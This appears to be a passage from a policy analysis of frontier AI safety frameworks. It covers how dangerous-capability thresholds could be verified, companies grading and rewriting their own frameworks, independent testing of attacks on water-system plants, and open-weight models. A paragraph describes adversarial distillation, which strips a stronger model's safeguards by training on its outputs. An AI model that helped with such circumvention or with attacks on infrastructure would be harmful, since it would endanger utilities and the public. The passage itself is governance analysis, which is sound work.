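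Developers could keep the threshold general but state exactly how they will apply it. A company might commit to treating a model as dangerous unless the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate on a stated attack is below 5 percent. Ten runs without a success would not be enough to clear the model, but 73 would. The company could replace the tasks as models improve without changing the rule. The choice of 5 percent would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept its commitment.

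### Companies that test themselves

The Michael Dukakis Institute complained that OpenAI created the scale, set the "Critical" threshold on it, and does the assessing itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of Google's framework, likewise found that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

A threshold also provides less assurance if the company it binds can rewrite it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful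 would set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, less than two weeks after Astra came close to the highest level. OpenAI presented the revision as an extension of its safeguards.

The best argument for developers testing their own models is that they can test a model while they are still training it, switch off its safeguards and pay for thousands of runs. They also don't always report only what favours them. The Michael Dukakis Institute conceded that OpenAI's disclosure was unusually good and included facts against its own interest.

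Dividing the work would keep most of these advantages. Developers could run frequent, cheap tests, and an independent body could run the plant simulation and the human trials before major releases. AISI already tests models from several companies, and OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on Astra. To test risks to water systems, the independent body would also need people who have run a treatment plant. RAND has proposed that regulators require developers to report uplift. This would give such tests legal force, provided the rules also defined the baseline against which uplift is measured.

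### Models outside the scheme

Closed models are the easiest to govern this way, but open-weight models are only months behind them, and a threshold in one company's policy doesn't bind other developers. Meserole described another way around the safeguards, called adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without the owner's permission. The new model gains much of the stronger model's ability but not its safeguards, and the developer can release it publicly.

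Open releases can also weaken the rules for closed models. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If a rival model is similarly capable and has few protections, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, and the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and the trust that oversees it must approve.

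Testing closed models is still worthwhile because the results show what freely available models will soon be able to do. Meserole warned that small, under-resourced operators in sectors such as water are particularly exposed, since automation could make it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled attackers would once have ignored. Developers could tell CISA and EPA as soon as a model first succeeds against a simulated plant with operators in it. If open-weight models took another four to seven months to catch up, the agencies could use that time to contact the utilities most at risk, starting with those whose control devices are still on the public internet.
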